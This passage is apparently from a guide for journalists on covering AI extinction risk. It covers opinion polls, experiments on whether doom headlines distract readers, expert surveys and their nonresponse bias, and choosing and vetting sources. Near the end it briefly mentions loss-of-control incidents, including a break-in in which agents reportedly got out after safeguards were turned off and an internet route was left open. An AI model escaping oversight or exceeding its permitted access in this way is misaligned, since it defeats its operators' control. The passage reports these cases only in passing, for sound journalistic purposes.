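| March 2025 | 37% | YouGov |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% | YouGov |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 45% | YouGov |

Concern fell by the end of 2024 and had recovered by the spring of 2026, months before the Anthropic researcher resigned. It was then almost exactly where it had been three years earlier. Small movements in this table mean little. Each of the recent polls has a margin of error of about 4 points, and the margin for the difference between two such polls is larger:

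√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points

The rise from 37 to 43 percent in 2025 only just exceeds that, and the further rise to 45 could easily be chance.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* extends the series to September 2026, but divides people by politics. Concern rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent among liberals, but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45 to 44 percent. This is the most striking change in any of the polls, and a national average could hide it. Because the comparison covers three years, it can't isolate the effect of one month's news.

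Quinnipiac asked Americans a broader question in both March and September 2026, about whether AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In September, 53 percent thought it would do more harm, little changed from March. Worry about jobs had already grown by March, when the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 70 percent expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56 percent in April 2025.

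SmarterArticles says that the September news "did move the numbers," citing *Politico*'s 63 percent. Its only earlier figure for belief that AI will destroy humanity is Yahoo's 53 percent, which came from a different question on a different scale. *Politico*'s polling began five days after the resignation, and the published accounts give no earlier result for the same question. These polls can't establish that the September coverage changed many minds, though it may well have.

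A slow rise in concern about AI complicates any such comparison. The Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reported growing worry before the September news. According to SmarterArticles, the share of people Pew found more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in mid-2026. An October 2026 poll would therefore have to find more concern than the trend predicts, not just more than the previous poll, to show that the resignation mattered.

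### The distraction argument

Many critics of extinction coverage worry more that it uses up attention than that it frightens people. The bioethicist Nancy Jecker and colleagues made this case in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2024. According to the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, they blame both the technology leaders who predict disaster and the reporters who invite them to. News outlets want clicks, and company leaders know that talk of remote disasters can draw attention away from the harm their products do now.

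Jecker's examples of that harm include an algorithm that denies a disabled applicant a loan and a racist one that keeps a prisoner from being considered for parole. Most people who run technology companies will never face either. Jecker worries about "what's not being said and where the spotlight isn't." The group thinks talk of catastrophe also crowds out discussion of AI's benefits, such as helping radiologists spot high-risk patients.

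*Nature*'s editors had made a similar demand in 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public debates risk, quotes their conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." In September 2026, Natasha Lennard's essay in *The Intercept* made the argument more political by directing it at the executives. Some of the public is also suspicious of their motives. In the *Politico* poll, 26 percent thought that AI leaders' warnings were marketing, though about half thought the leaders believed them.

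These writers claim that readers who hear about extinction will care less about bias or job losses, that newsrooms will cover those subjects less, and that politicians will neglect them. Each claim could be true without the others, and experiments on readers can test only the first.

### Testing the argument on readers

The best test so far is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), published in *PNAS*. Hoes and Gilardi, both political scientists, ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, none of whom took part twice. The first, in February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

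Each experiment had four groups. One saw five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second saw five about immediate harms, a third saw five about benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone or political slant would not distort the results.

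Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they said how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question combined different ideas, so they added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The third experiment used all three measures.

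The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, some results will look significant by luck, so they also report P-values adjusted for the number of tests. By convention, a result is significant if its P-value is below 0.05. The table gives the effects of the extinction headlines.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change in points | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
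| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
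| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading five alarming headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, a modest effect that appeared in both experiments that used the scale. Six of the seven ratings for immediate harm also rose, although only one of those increases was significant after adjustment. These ratings should have fallen if extinction stories distracted readers from immediate harms. The control group was more worried about immediate harms than existential ones, on both capability and likelihood, and the headlines did not reverse that order.

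The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which the distraction argument predicts. Its adjusted P-value of 0.051 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Adjusting for 69 hypotheses reduces false positives but also makes a real distraction effect easier to miss, so this result deserves more attention than the paper's title suggests. The best reason to discount it is that the larger third experiment repeated the measure and found a small change in the other direction.

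Hoes states the finding more cautiously than the paper's title. In a University of Zurich press release, she says only that talking about distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to current ones.

### What the experiments leave open

Participants rated each risk separately, so they could rate every risk highly even though, as Richards and colleagues pointed out, attention is limited. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some questions that forced a choice, such as ranking the risks, and asked participants how important other social problems were and whether they would sign a petition. But they based their published conclusion about distraction on the separate ratings.

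The experiments also measured opinions immediately after a single exposure. Someone who reads about extinction every week for three years might lose interest in loan algorithms, or might become more suspicious of AI in general. The polls weakly support the second possibility, since concern about jobs grew as extinction became a public issue. But that is only a correlation, and people have many other reasons to worry about their jobs.

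The claim that extinction risk has pushed present harms out of the news needs different evidence. In the coverage that Allaham and colleagues collected up to October 2024, societal harms such as job losses came up about seven times as often as existential risk. At that ratio, extinction can't have pushed present harms out of the news, though it may have taken space from particular stories. The ratio could be very different after September 2026.

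The most important gap in the evidence is the effect on politicians' attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against individuals being distracted but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. Britain's House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said that they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee behind that finding still would not rule out a catastrophe.

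There is good evidence against the claim that extinction stories distract readers from present harms. The claim that they distract governments is plausible, but there is little evidence either way. To test it properly, someone would need to count hearings, bills and research grants on subjects such as algorithmic bias before and after surges in extinction coverage. Until then, reporters who quote the distraction argument should say whether the speaker means readers or governments.

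### Longer arguments and other messengers

Kestin and Soares studied a stronger intervention than five headlines. They measured how a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026 affected the views of its audience of about 180 people. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI threatens extinction. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience had another 13 minutes.

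Before and after the event, attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." They were asked to assume that AI companies could proceed largely unimpeded. Eighty-nine people answered both surveys.

The median answer moved from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range. Kestin and Soares report this as a rise from 50 to 70 percent, using the middle of each range. This can make the change look more widespread than it was, because a median can jump a whole range when a few people near the middle change their answers. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answers, 29 went up and six went down.

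Newcomers moved most:

| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among experts is based on only two people, too few to draw any conclusion. The gradient among the other groups is more believable. If it holds elsewhere, coverage will most affect readers who are new to the argument, who are also the least able to tell whether a story is fair.

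The audience was not representative of the general public. People had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their median estimate beforehand was 50 percent, compared with the 5 percent AI researchers gave in 2023 to a similar question. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk. Some people may have raised their estimates out of politeness, even though they answered anonymously, and nobody checked whether the change lasted a week. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study. A reporter can use the study as evidence that an hour of argument changes some interested people's estimates, but not as an estimate of what the public would think if it were better informed.

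Campaigners have run their own tests, with a different aim. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), whose organisations include the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, argue that messages about extinction have failed to produce lasting public action. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't see where they fit into the story. They say concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. This is consistent with Hoes and Gilardi, because a headline can raise someone's estimate of a risk without getting them to act.

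Who gives a warning may matter as much as what it says. In its first round of testing, Engagious tested a message telling people to worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had issued warnings. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. This was a commercial firm's message test, but the result fits the political gap in YouGov's series. It also fits a Quinnipiac poll in which 74 percent of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People can distrust an executive even when they believe the executive's warning is sincere. A story that relies only on company leaders is therefore likely to leave part of its audience unconvinced, whatever the merits of the warning.

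## Establishing how expert opinion is spread

Before quoting anyone on AI and extinction, a reporter needs to know whether the speaker represents most of the field, a sizeable minority or almost nobody. Surveys can show this roughly, but interviews can't, because researchers with strong opinions are the most likely to give them. In the best survey so far, from 2023, the median AI researcher gave a 5 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. More than a thousand respondents gave it at least 10 percent, and more than a thousand gave it less than 5 percent. So it is wrong to write either that experts expect AI to kill everyone or that serious researchers aren't worried.

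Climate reporters have an easier job because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) regularly publishes statements of what climate scientists agree on. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) urges AI's biggest conference to learn from the IPCC, but concedes that most AI researchers have never worked on a consensus. Until they do, AI reporters have to work with surveys.

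### The 2023 survey

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 results in full and appeared in a journal only in October 2025. The team looked for everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They emailed 18,459 working addresses, offered $50 to take part, and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 percent.

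The survey asked all participants to assume that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". It also asked each participant one of three questions, chosen at random, about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species."

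| What people estimated | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run result, assuming such machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The answers behind the second and third rows differ only slightly, even though the median doubles. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median was 5 when 47 percent of them gave 10 or more, and 10 when 51 percent did. Still, the third row shouldn't be higher at all, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all of them together. Part of the gap may be chance. The rest probably has the same cause as the YouGov result on nuclear weapons, where people worried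 more about a danger once the pollster had named it.

Grace and colleagues describe the threshold in the last column as "at least" 10 percent in one place and "greater than" 10 percent in another. Only "at least" fits the third row, because if 51 percent of people had answered above 10 percent, the median would also have been above 10 percent. Many people answered exactly 10 percent, so a reporter who uses the wrong phrase could misstate the share of respondents by a wide margin.

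The survey had no question about extinction alone. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 reply to critics, acknowledges that this makes it unclear how much of the 5 percent refers to everyone dying. Some respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments, and the group suspects that literal extinction accounts for only a small part. A headline reporting a 5 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity therefore overstates what the researchers found.

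The survey's respondents also don't divide neatly into optimists and pessimists. Sixty-eight percent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. Many sources whom a reporter would quote for reassurance may hold the same view, so it is worth asking them whether they do.

The figures are also old. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 to 38 percent, even though researchers came to expect human-level AI 13 years sooner. Opinion can evidently change a good deal in a year, and a lot has happened since 2023. For example, respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but AI has already solved several such problems. AI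 Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but still described the results as "coming soon" in its October 2025 reply. Anyone quoting the 2023 figures should check whether the newer ones are out and, if not, give the year.

### One set of answers, three headlines

Suppose ten experts estimate the chance of catastrophe, and their answers, in percent, are 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 90. The median is the midpoint between the fifth and sixth answers, which is 5. The mean is the total divided by ten:

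(0 + 0 + 1 + 2 + 5 + 5 + 10 + 20 + 40 + 90) ÷ 10 = 17.3

Four of the ten said at least 10 percent. An editor could truthfully print any of these:

- *Typical expert sees 5 percent chance of AI catastrophe*
- *Experts put risk of AI catastrophe at 17 percent on average*
- *Four in ten experts see at least a 10 percent chance of AI catastrophe*

The mean depends heavily on one person. If the expert who said 90 had said 20, the mean would drop to 10.3, while the median and the four-in-ten figure would not change. The median hides extreme answers, and would still be 5 if the top four experts had all said 99. The third headline depends on the threshold the editor chooses. If the threshold were more than 10 percent instead of at least 10 percent, four in ten would become three in ten.

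A reporter with room for two sentences can avoid most of this by giving the median and then the spread. For the invented group, the reporter could write that the median was 5 percent, that two people saw no risk and that one thought catastrophe almost certain.

Reporters also get these numbers wrong. The science site IFLScience wrote that the "mean prediction" in the 2023 survey was 5 percent, but that was the median. The mean was 9 percent on the question that everyone answered. A worse mistake is to turn "the median estimate was 5 percent" into "5 percent of experts think AI could destroy humanity." The median estimate is how likely the typical researcher considers the outcome, not how many researchers consider it possible. Since 58 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, the mistake makes a majority look like a small minority. The same confusion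 can also exaggerate experts' concern, as when "51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance" becomes "half of AI researchers expect the end of humanity."

### The case against the survey

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from researchers soon after the first results came out. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He complained that some of them made respondents assume that machines will eventually outdo humans at everything, which not every researcher accepts. The question in the first row of the table does include this assumption. The other three don't, and the answers to them were at least as high, so the assumption can't explain the result.

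Dietterich's other objection is better. He doubts that most respondents did a careful risk analysis, and the survey's median completion time of 16 minutes was hardly long enough for one. The answers on timing support him. One group of respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and another group estimated the same for every occupation. The two dates should be nearly the same, but the combined forecasts were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents know AI but have no special skill at forecasting. The survey is good evidence of what researchers think, but much weaker evidence of what will happen.

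Some of those who gave 5 percent may also have meant something far smaller. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of other rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. AI Impacts answers that a person with a tiny number in mind would type 0 or 1, not 5, and that many respondents typed 10 or more. This is a reasonable reply, but the next survey could test it by showing the same examples to a random half of the researchers.

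Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objected to the choice of conferences, which left out the two main ones on AI and ethics. She is right, and a higher response rate wouldn't help, because people who publish only at those conferences were never invited. The group is accurately described as "researchers who publish at the main technical conferences", not as "AI experts". Mitchell also guessed that busy senior people would be less likely to reply. Grace and colleagues confirmed this, finding that researchers with at least 1,000 citations replied at only 69 percent of the normal rate, but that seniority made little difference to the answers.

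AI Impacts has received funding from backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and treats AI as a leading threat to humanity. AI Impacts says that funding for such work is easy to find and that much of it goes to respondents, to reduce bias. This isn't very reassuring, because a team can share its funders' outlook without any pressure from them. The team has also published its questions and anonymised data, which is more reassuring because readers can check them, but a reporter should still mention the funding.

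### What the people who didn't reply could change

Nonresponse bias is the distortion that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. With a 15 percent response rate, it could in principle be enormous. The share of everyone invited who would give at least 10 percent is:

(0.15 × share among those who replied) + (0.85 × share among those who didn't)

In the survey, the first share was 38 percent on the question that everyone was asked. Nobody knows the second share, but it must be between 0 and 100 percent.

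| If this share of nonrespondents would give at least 10% | the share of everyone invited is |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6% |
| 19% (half the rate among respondents) | 22% |
| 38% (the same rate) | 38% |
| 57% (half as high again) | 54% |
| 100% | 91% |

The survey alone therefore proves only that the true figure is between 6 and 91 percent. The median is even less secure. Fifty-eight percent of respondents gave at least 5 percent, but if just under 49 percent of nonrespondents would have done so, the median for the whole group would fall below 5 percent. A ten-point gap between respondents and nonrespondents would not be surprising.

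To narrow the range, researchers need evidence about the people who did not reply. Grace and colleagues compared public information on 589 of them with the same information on 369 people who did. Women and people working in industry were noticeably less common among those who replied. But women were only about a tenth of either group, and most of the characteristics the team checked had no significant link to people's answers. This makes a huge bias less likely, although two researchers with the same job and citation count can still disagree completely about extinction.

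The invitation also described the topic only as "the future of AI progress," so few people could have accepted or declined because of the extinction questions. But another 492 people opened the survey and, like Dietterich, answered nothing. Even if all of them would have put the risk below 10 percent, including them would lower the share who put it at 10 percent or more only from 38 to about 32 percent.

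AI Impacts' best argument rests on the respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median on the extinction questions was also 5 percent, so a rush of worried enthusiasts can't have produced the result. But this answers only half of the complaint, because removing the enthusiasts from a sample doesn't account for any sceptics who chose not to respond. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people a quick way to explain why they were declining. Only 12 did, which is far too few to settle anything. Two of them declined partly because of the consequences they expected from such research, such as drawing attention to long-term risks at the expense of current problems.

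The most convincing evidence would come from offering a random sample of nonrespondents much larger payments to take the survey, as AI Impacts itself suggests. If their answers were much like those of the original respondents, the second share in the formula would be close to 38 percent. Until someone does this, journalists can accurately write "about four in ten of the researchers who replied", but "four in ten AI researchers" is a guess, though probably not a very bad one.

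### How the answer changes with the group

Estimates depend a great deal on who takes the survey. Grace and colleagues summarise several other surveys, including a 2022 forecasting exercise with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

| Group | Year | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
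| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2022 | the same | 2% |
| AI experts | 2022 | the same | 3% |
| General existential risk experts | 2022 | the same | 4.75% |
| AI researchers at two conferences | 2019 | Extremely bad result of human-level AI | 2% |
| AI researchers at six venues | 2023 | the same | 5% |

The AI experts' median was 3 percent, about eight times the superforecasters' median. Knowledge of AI and skill at forecasting are different things, and it isn't clear which should count for more here. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody has a track record of predicting extinction. The expert groups were also small, and the margin of uncertainty around the AI experts' median ran from about 0.5 to 10 percent.

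A newer exercise suggests that much of the disagreement is about speed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts put the chance of a deadly AI catastrophe five times higher if AI progresses rapidly than if it progresses slowly. In the rapid case, they attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI. The threshold was the death of 10 percent of the world's population, so these are not extinction forecasts. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a large one. Reporters can put that question to both sides, which makes this finding more useful to them than another median.

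The AI Impacts survey is compatible with a larger one that seems to contradict it. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers, which Tech Brew (2025) dates to the summer of 2024. The team's summary, published by the Responsible AI UK programme as *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers its title with "Our survey suggests not." But the survey asked, "What worries you most about AI?" A researcher who sees a 10 percent chance of extinction in the distant future could honestly answer "misinformation," which is already here. Similarly, when the AI Impacts respondents rated 11 possible problems, 86 percent thought misinformation deserved substantial or extreme concern, and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh.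 Extinction is seldom a researcher's main worry, but many researchers still give it a chance that would be alarming in any other field.

The London survey also had a response rate of 4 percent, according to AI Impacts, a competitor. At that rate, any of its results could in theory have been almost completely different if everyone had responded.

Familiarity with the arguments may matter too. Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts found that the least worried were also the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. Only 21 percent of all respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence," the technical name for Hinton's point about subgoals. It could be that sceptics would worry more if they knew the arguments, or that people who already worry look for the arguments while people who find them silly stop reading. The Harvard event, where newcomers raised their estimates after an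 hour of argument, lends some support to the first explanation. But the AI Impacts respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave only slightly higher estimates than those who hadn't. A reporter shouldn't use Field's result to dismiss sceptics as uninformed, because some of them, such as LeCun and Jordan, have certainly heard the arguments.

Self-selection is even stronger in surveys of people who work on AI safety, such as one of 59 safety leaders in February 2026. Most people enter the field because they think the danger is serious. Their answers can show how specialists differ over timing and priorities, but presenting their average as the view of AI experts in general would be misleading.

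The newest survey in the news is from November 2026. More than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). In 2023, only 35 percent of AI Impacts respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic, and 39 percent preferred faster progress. In the London survey a year later, about four in ten opposed developing AI as fast as possible and 29 percent supported it. Opinion may well have shifted towards caution, and the events of 2026 would be a good reason. But the three surveys put different questions to different groups, and someone can want a slowdown because of jobs or cyberattacks without expecting extinction. Before using the November figure, a reporter should find the original survey and check who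 was asked, how many replied and what the options were.

### Questions to ask of any survey

1. *Who could have taken part?* A list of authors from named conferences is open to checking. "Leading experts," chosen by the organisers, is not.
2. *How many people got an invitation, and how many replied?* A large sample doesn't make up for a low response rate.
3. *What exactly did they estimate?* The answer should include the event, the deadline and anything they had to assume.
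4. *Did they give probabilities at all?* MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) announces a study in which 272 specialists from 37 countries decided which AI risks deserve priority. A risk can come top of such a list and still be unlikely.
5. *When did they answer?* The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, surveyed American national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026. In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the lead author notes that the recent incidents involving loss of control of advanced models all happened after the survey closed and would probably have changed the results.
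6. *Who paid, and are the questions and data public?*

A signed letter fails nearly all of these tests. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the total soon passed 1,200. The signatures show that at least that many insiders were willing to support the request in public, which is newsworthy, especially as they include OpenAI's chief scientist. They don't show what share of the workforce agrees, because nobody counted the employees who read the statement and rejected it, and someone who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared for their job or never seen the statement.

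Like the 2023 extinction statement, the text gives no probability, and people signed it for different reasons. The signatories warn that AI could outrun people's ability to control it, but the text doesn't mention extinction. They ask for the means to slow down rather than for a slowdown now. A reporter can say how many people signed and what they asked for, but would have to ask them how likely they think extinction is.

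## Choosing experts and disclosing their interests

Studies of AI coverage repeatedly find that reporters rely heavily on people who work for AI companies or have close ties to them, and that among academics they return to a few familiar names. This tends to make ordinary technology stories more favorable to the product, but it may have the opposite effect in stories about extinction, because some of the most frightening quotes come from the companies' own staff.

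A good approach is for reporters to break a story's claim into parts, find someone qualified to speak about each part, and tell readers what every source stands to gain. A source's interests are a reason to check what they say, but don't show that it is wrong.

### Whom reporters quote

In *An Industry-Led Debate*, written for the Reuters Institute, Brennen and Nielsen examined eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets in 2018. Nearly 60 percent of the articles focused on new products, announcements and initiatives, including running shoes and sex robots, according to the institute's summary, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. A third of the sources came from industry, nearly twice the share from universities and six times the share from government. (The summary says a third of articles, but the researchers later said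 a third of individual sources, which fits the comparison better.) Elon Musk was mentioned in 12 percent of the articles.

A year later the institute studied news coverage of AI academics. In *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019) listed the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States, then counted how often 34 British and 80 American news outlets had mentioned each person since 1980.

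| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Academics with industry ties, out of 150 | 20 | 29 |
| Their share of academic citations | 15.0% | 19.3% |
| Their share of news mentions | 56.6% | 71.9% |
| Share of news mentions for the ten most mentioned people | 76.9% | 70.0% |
| Academics whom the news never mentioned | 92 | 84 |

On average, British academics with industry ties were mentioned in the news about 8.5 times as often as those without. For American academics, the ratio was about 11. A statistical model that accounted for other differences between the academics gave larger but very uncertain ratios, about 35 for the British and 21 for the Americans. The researchers found no significant link between how often other scientists cited an academic and how often the news did.

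These figures don't prove that a company job brings press attention. Technology companies were hiring prominent professors at the time, so in some cases the fame may have come first. The count also includes articles that mention people without quoting them. But the journalists Brennen and colleagues interviewed described habits that would produce this pattern. Finding a new source takes time and may not yield a usable quote, so reporters stick with someone who "has got a plausible manner and speaks well." Some also admitted to reusing quotes from press releases and other outlets' articles, so one interview can put the same person in many stories.

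Later studies give a more mixed picture. In their study of eight newspapers from 2020 to 2022, discussed earlier, Zai and colleagues also recorded who had standing, meaning who appeared in the news as a speaker with a view rather than as someone others discussed. Journalists voiced 62.6 percent of the storylines about AI, people from business 13.4 percent and scientists 11.5 percent. Business did not dominate even when journalists are left out, with about 36 percent of the remaining storylines compared with about 31 percent for scientists.

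*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) found a much larger gap at the *New York Times*. In a sample of the paper's AI coverage from January to March 2024, 67 percent of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry, while only 3.5 percent of the people mentioned came from civil society organisations. Barakat doesn't give the number of articles, and a newspaper covering a company's product launch or lawsuit will usually quote the company. The findings about labels are more useful. Reporters called people from industry "AI experts" but described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert," which suggests that they saw expertise as normally belonging to the companies.

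The newest detailed evidence comes from Germany. Lüders, Promies and colleagues, in *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, analysed ten newspapers from November 2022 to April 2024 and found scientists and businesspeople almost equally common. The coverage lacked independent assessment of how the technology works. In the United States, Lee and Park's *Framing Generative AI* included quoted sources in its analysis of the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, but it was published in January 2026, months before the summer's hacking incidents. None of these figures shows who spoke in the extinction stories of September 2026.

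An article's tone is related to its choice of sources. Vicsek and colleagues sorted their 208 American articles by whether the people cited had a stake in the AI product under discussion. They counted university researchers who were developing a product as having a stake.

| People cited | Articles | Mainly costs | Mainly benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake | 52 | 21% | 71% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 32% | 46% |
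| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 71% | 12% |

Some of this gap must come from reporters who decided to write a critical article and then looked for critics. Even so, the first group of articles gave readers little reason to doubt the product. The *New York Times* did better than the *Journal* because its reporters more often added their own criticism when every source had a stake.

This result may not hold for coverage of extinction risk, because the articles mostly concerned existing products, which their makers praised. An AI company's employee may now be the most alarmed person in a story, and an independent professor the calmest. Quoting outsiders is still a good idea, but nobody can assume how they will change the tone.

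### Matching the expert to the claim

Lüders and colleagues distinguish two kinds of "AI expert". Some can build AI systems without necessarily being able to explain how they work. Others study how the systems work, what effects they have and where they fail. One person can do both, but a reporter who wants to know whether a safety method is reliable needs someone with the second kind of expertise, and German newspapers mostly featured people with the first. Neither kind helps much in predicting what a parliament would do in an emergency.

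Most extinction stories contain at least four different questions:

| Question | Whom to ask | What to ask them |
|---|---|---|
| What does the model do now? | People who have tested it, preferably including some from outside the company | Did you see this yourself, and may I see the results? |
| Do the methods of controlling it work? | Researchers who try to break such methods, as well as those who design them | How hard has anyone tried to make it fail? |
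| How likely is an event that has never happened? | Forecasters, and AI researchers who disagree with one another | How did you get that number, and what would change it? |
| What would society do? | Specialists in government, law, economics, security or disasters | Who would have the authority to stop it, and have they ever used it? |

The claim that the Hugging Face break-in shows AI could soon escape human control calls for several kinds of expertise. Investigators with access to the logs are best placed to say what the agents did, and security researchers to say whether better security would have stopped them. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell was also well placed to comment on both questions. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, reports her saying that OpenAI had turned off safeguards and accidentally left the model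 a route to the internet. Ball adds that the operators could have switched the AI off at any time "had they been paying attention." That may be right technically, but someone who studies industrial accidents could say more than a computer scientist about how often operators fail to pay attention, because that depends on people and companies.

This step is easy to skip when an expert has a great reputation. Ball complains that commentators cite Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize as a reason to believe his warnings, without mentioning that cognitive scientists despair at his claims about consciousness. Ball makes the same complaint about optimists such as Demis Hassabis, also a Nobel laureate, who predicts that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade. The relevant experts on that claim are people who develop drugs, and Ball says they are stunned by it. Hinton's prize is good evidence that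 he understands neural networks, which matters for the first two questions in the table, but it is much weaker evidence on the fourth.

The third question is awkward because no profession has a record of predicting human extinction. Reporters can still ask experts for estimates, but they should present the answers as judgments and always ask for the reasoning. Ball points out that nobody seemed curious how an Anthropic researcher had reached his widely quoted figure of at least 10 percent.

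### What different sources know

Current employees of AI companies are often the only people who have used the newest models, so there may be no substitute for them as sources on what those models do in tests. The subheading of Ball's article says that working in the industry makes people "less reliable commentators, not more." That is too sweeping, though it is partly right when employees talk about politics or the future of humanity. Employees also depend on the company for their salary and usually for shares or options. It is hard to say whether the shares encourage or discourage frightening claims about a model's power, since such claims may excite investors but could also lead to regulation that may deter them.

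Reporters like former employees as sources because they can usually speak more freely than current ones. Vicsek and colleagues found that the costs of AI dominated in 56 percent of the 32 articles that cited a former employee, compared with 30 percent of the articles that cited someone currently at a company. This doesn't show what the typical leaver thinks, because people who leave unhappy have more reason to call a journalist than people who leave for a better salary. A reporter should find out what the person worked on, how long they stayed and whether an agreement limits what they can say. The reporter should also ask when they left, since knowledge of unreleased models goes out of date within months. Length of service became an issue with Jacob Coxon, whose resignation started the September coverage. If someone gave up valuable shares in order to speak, that is good evidence that they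 are sincere, though they may still be wrong.

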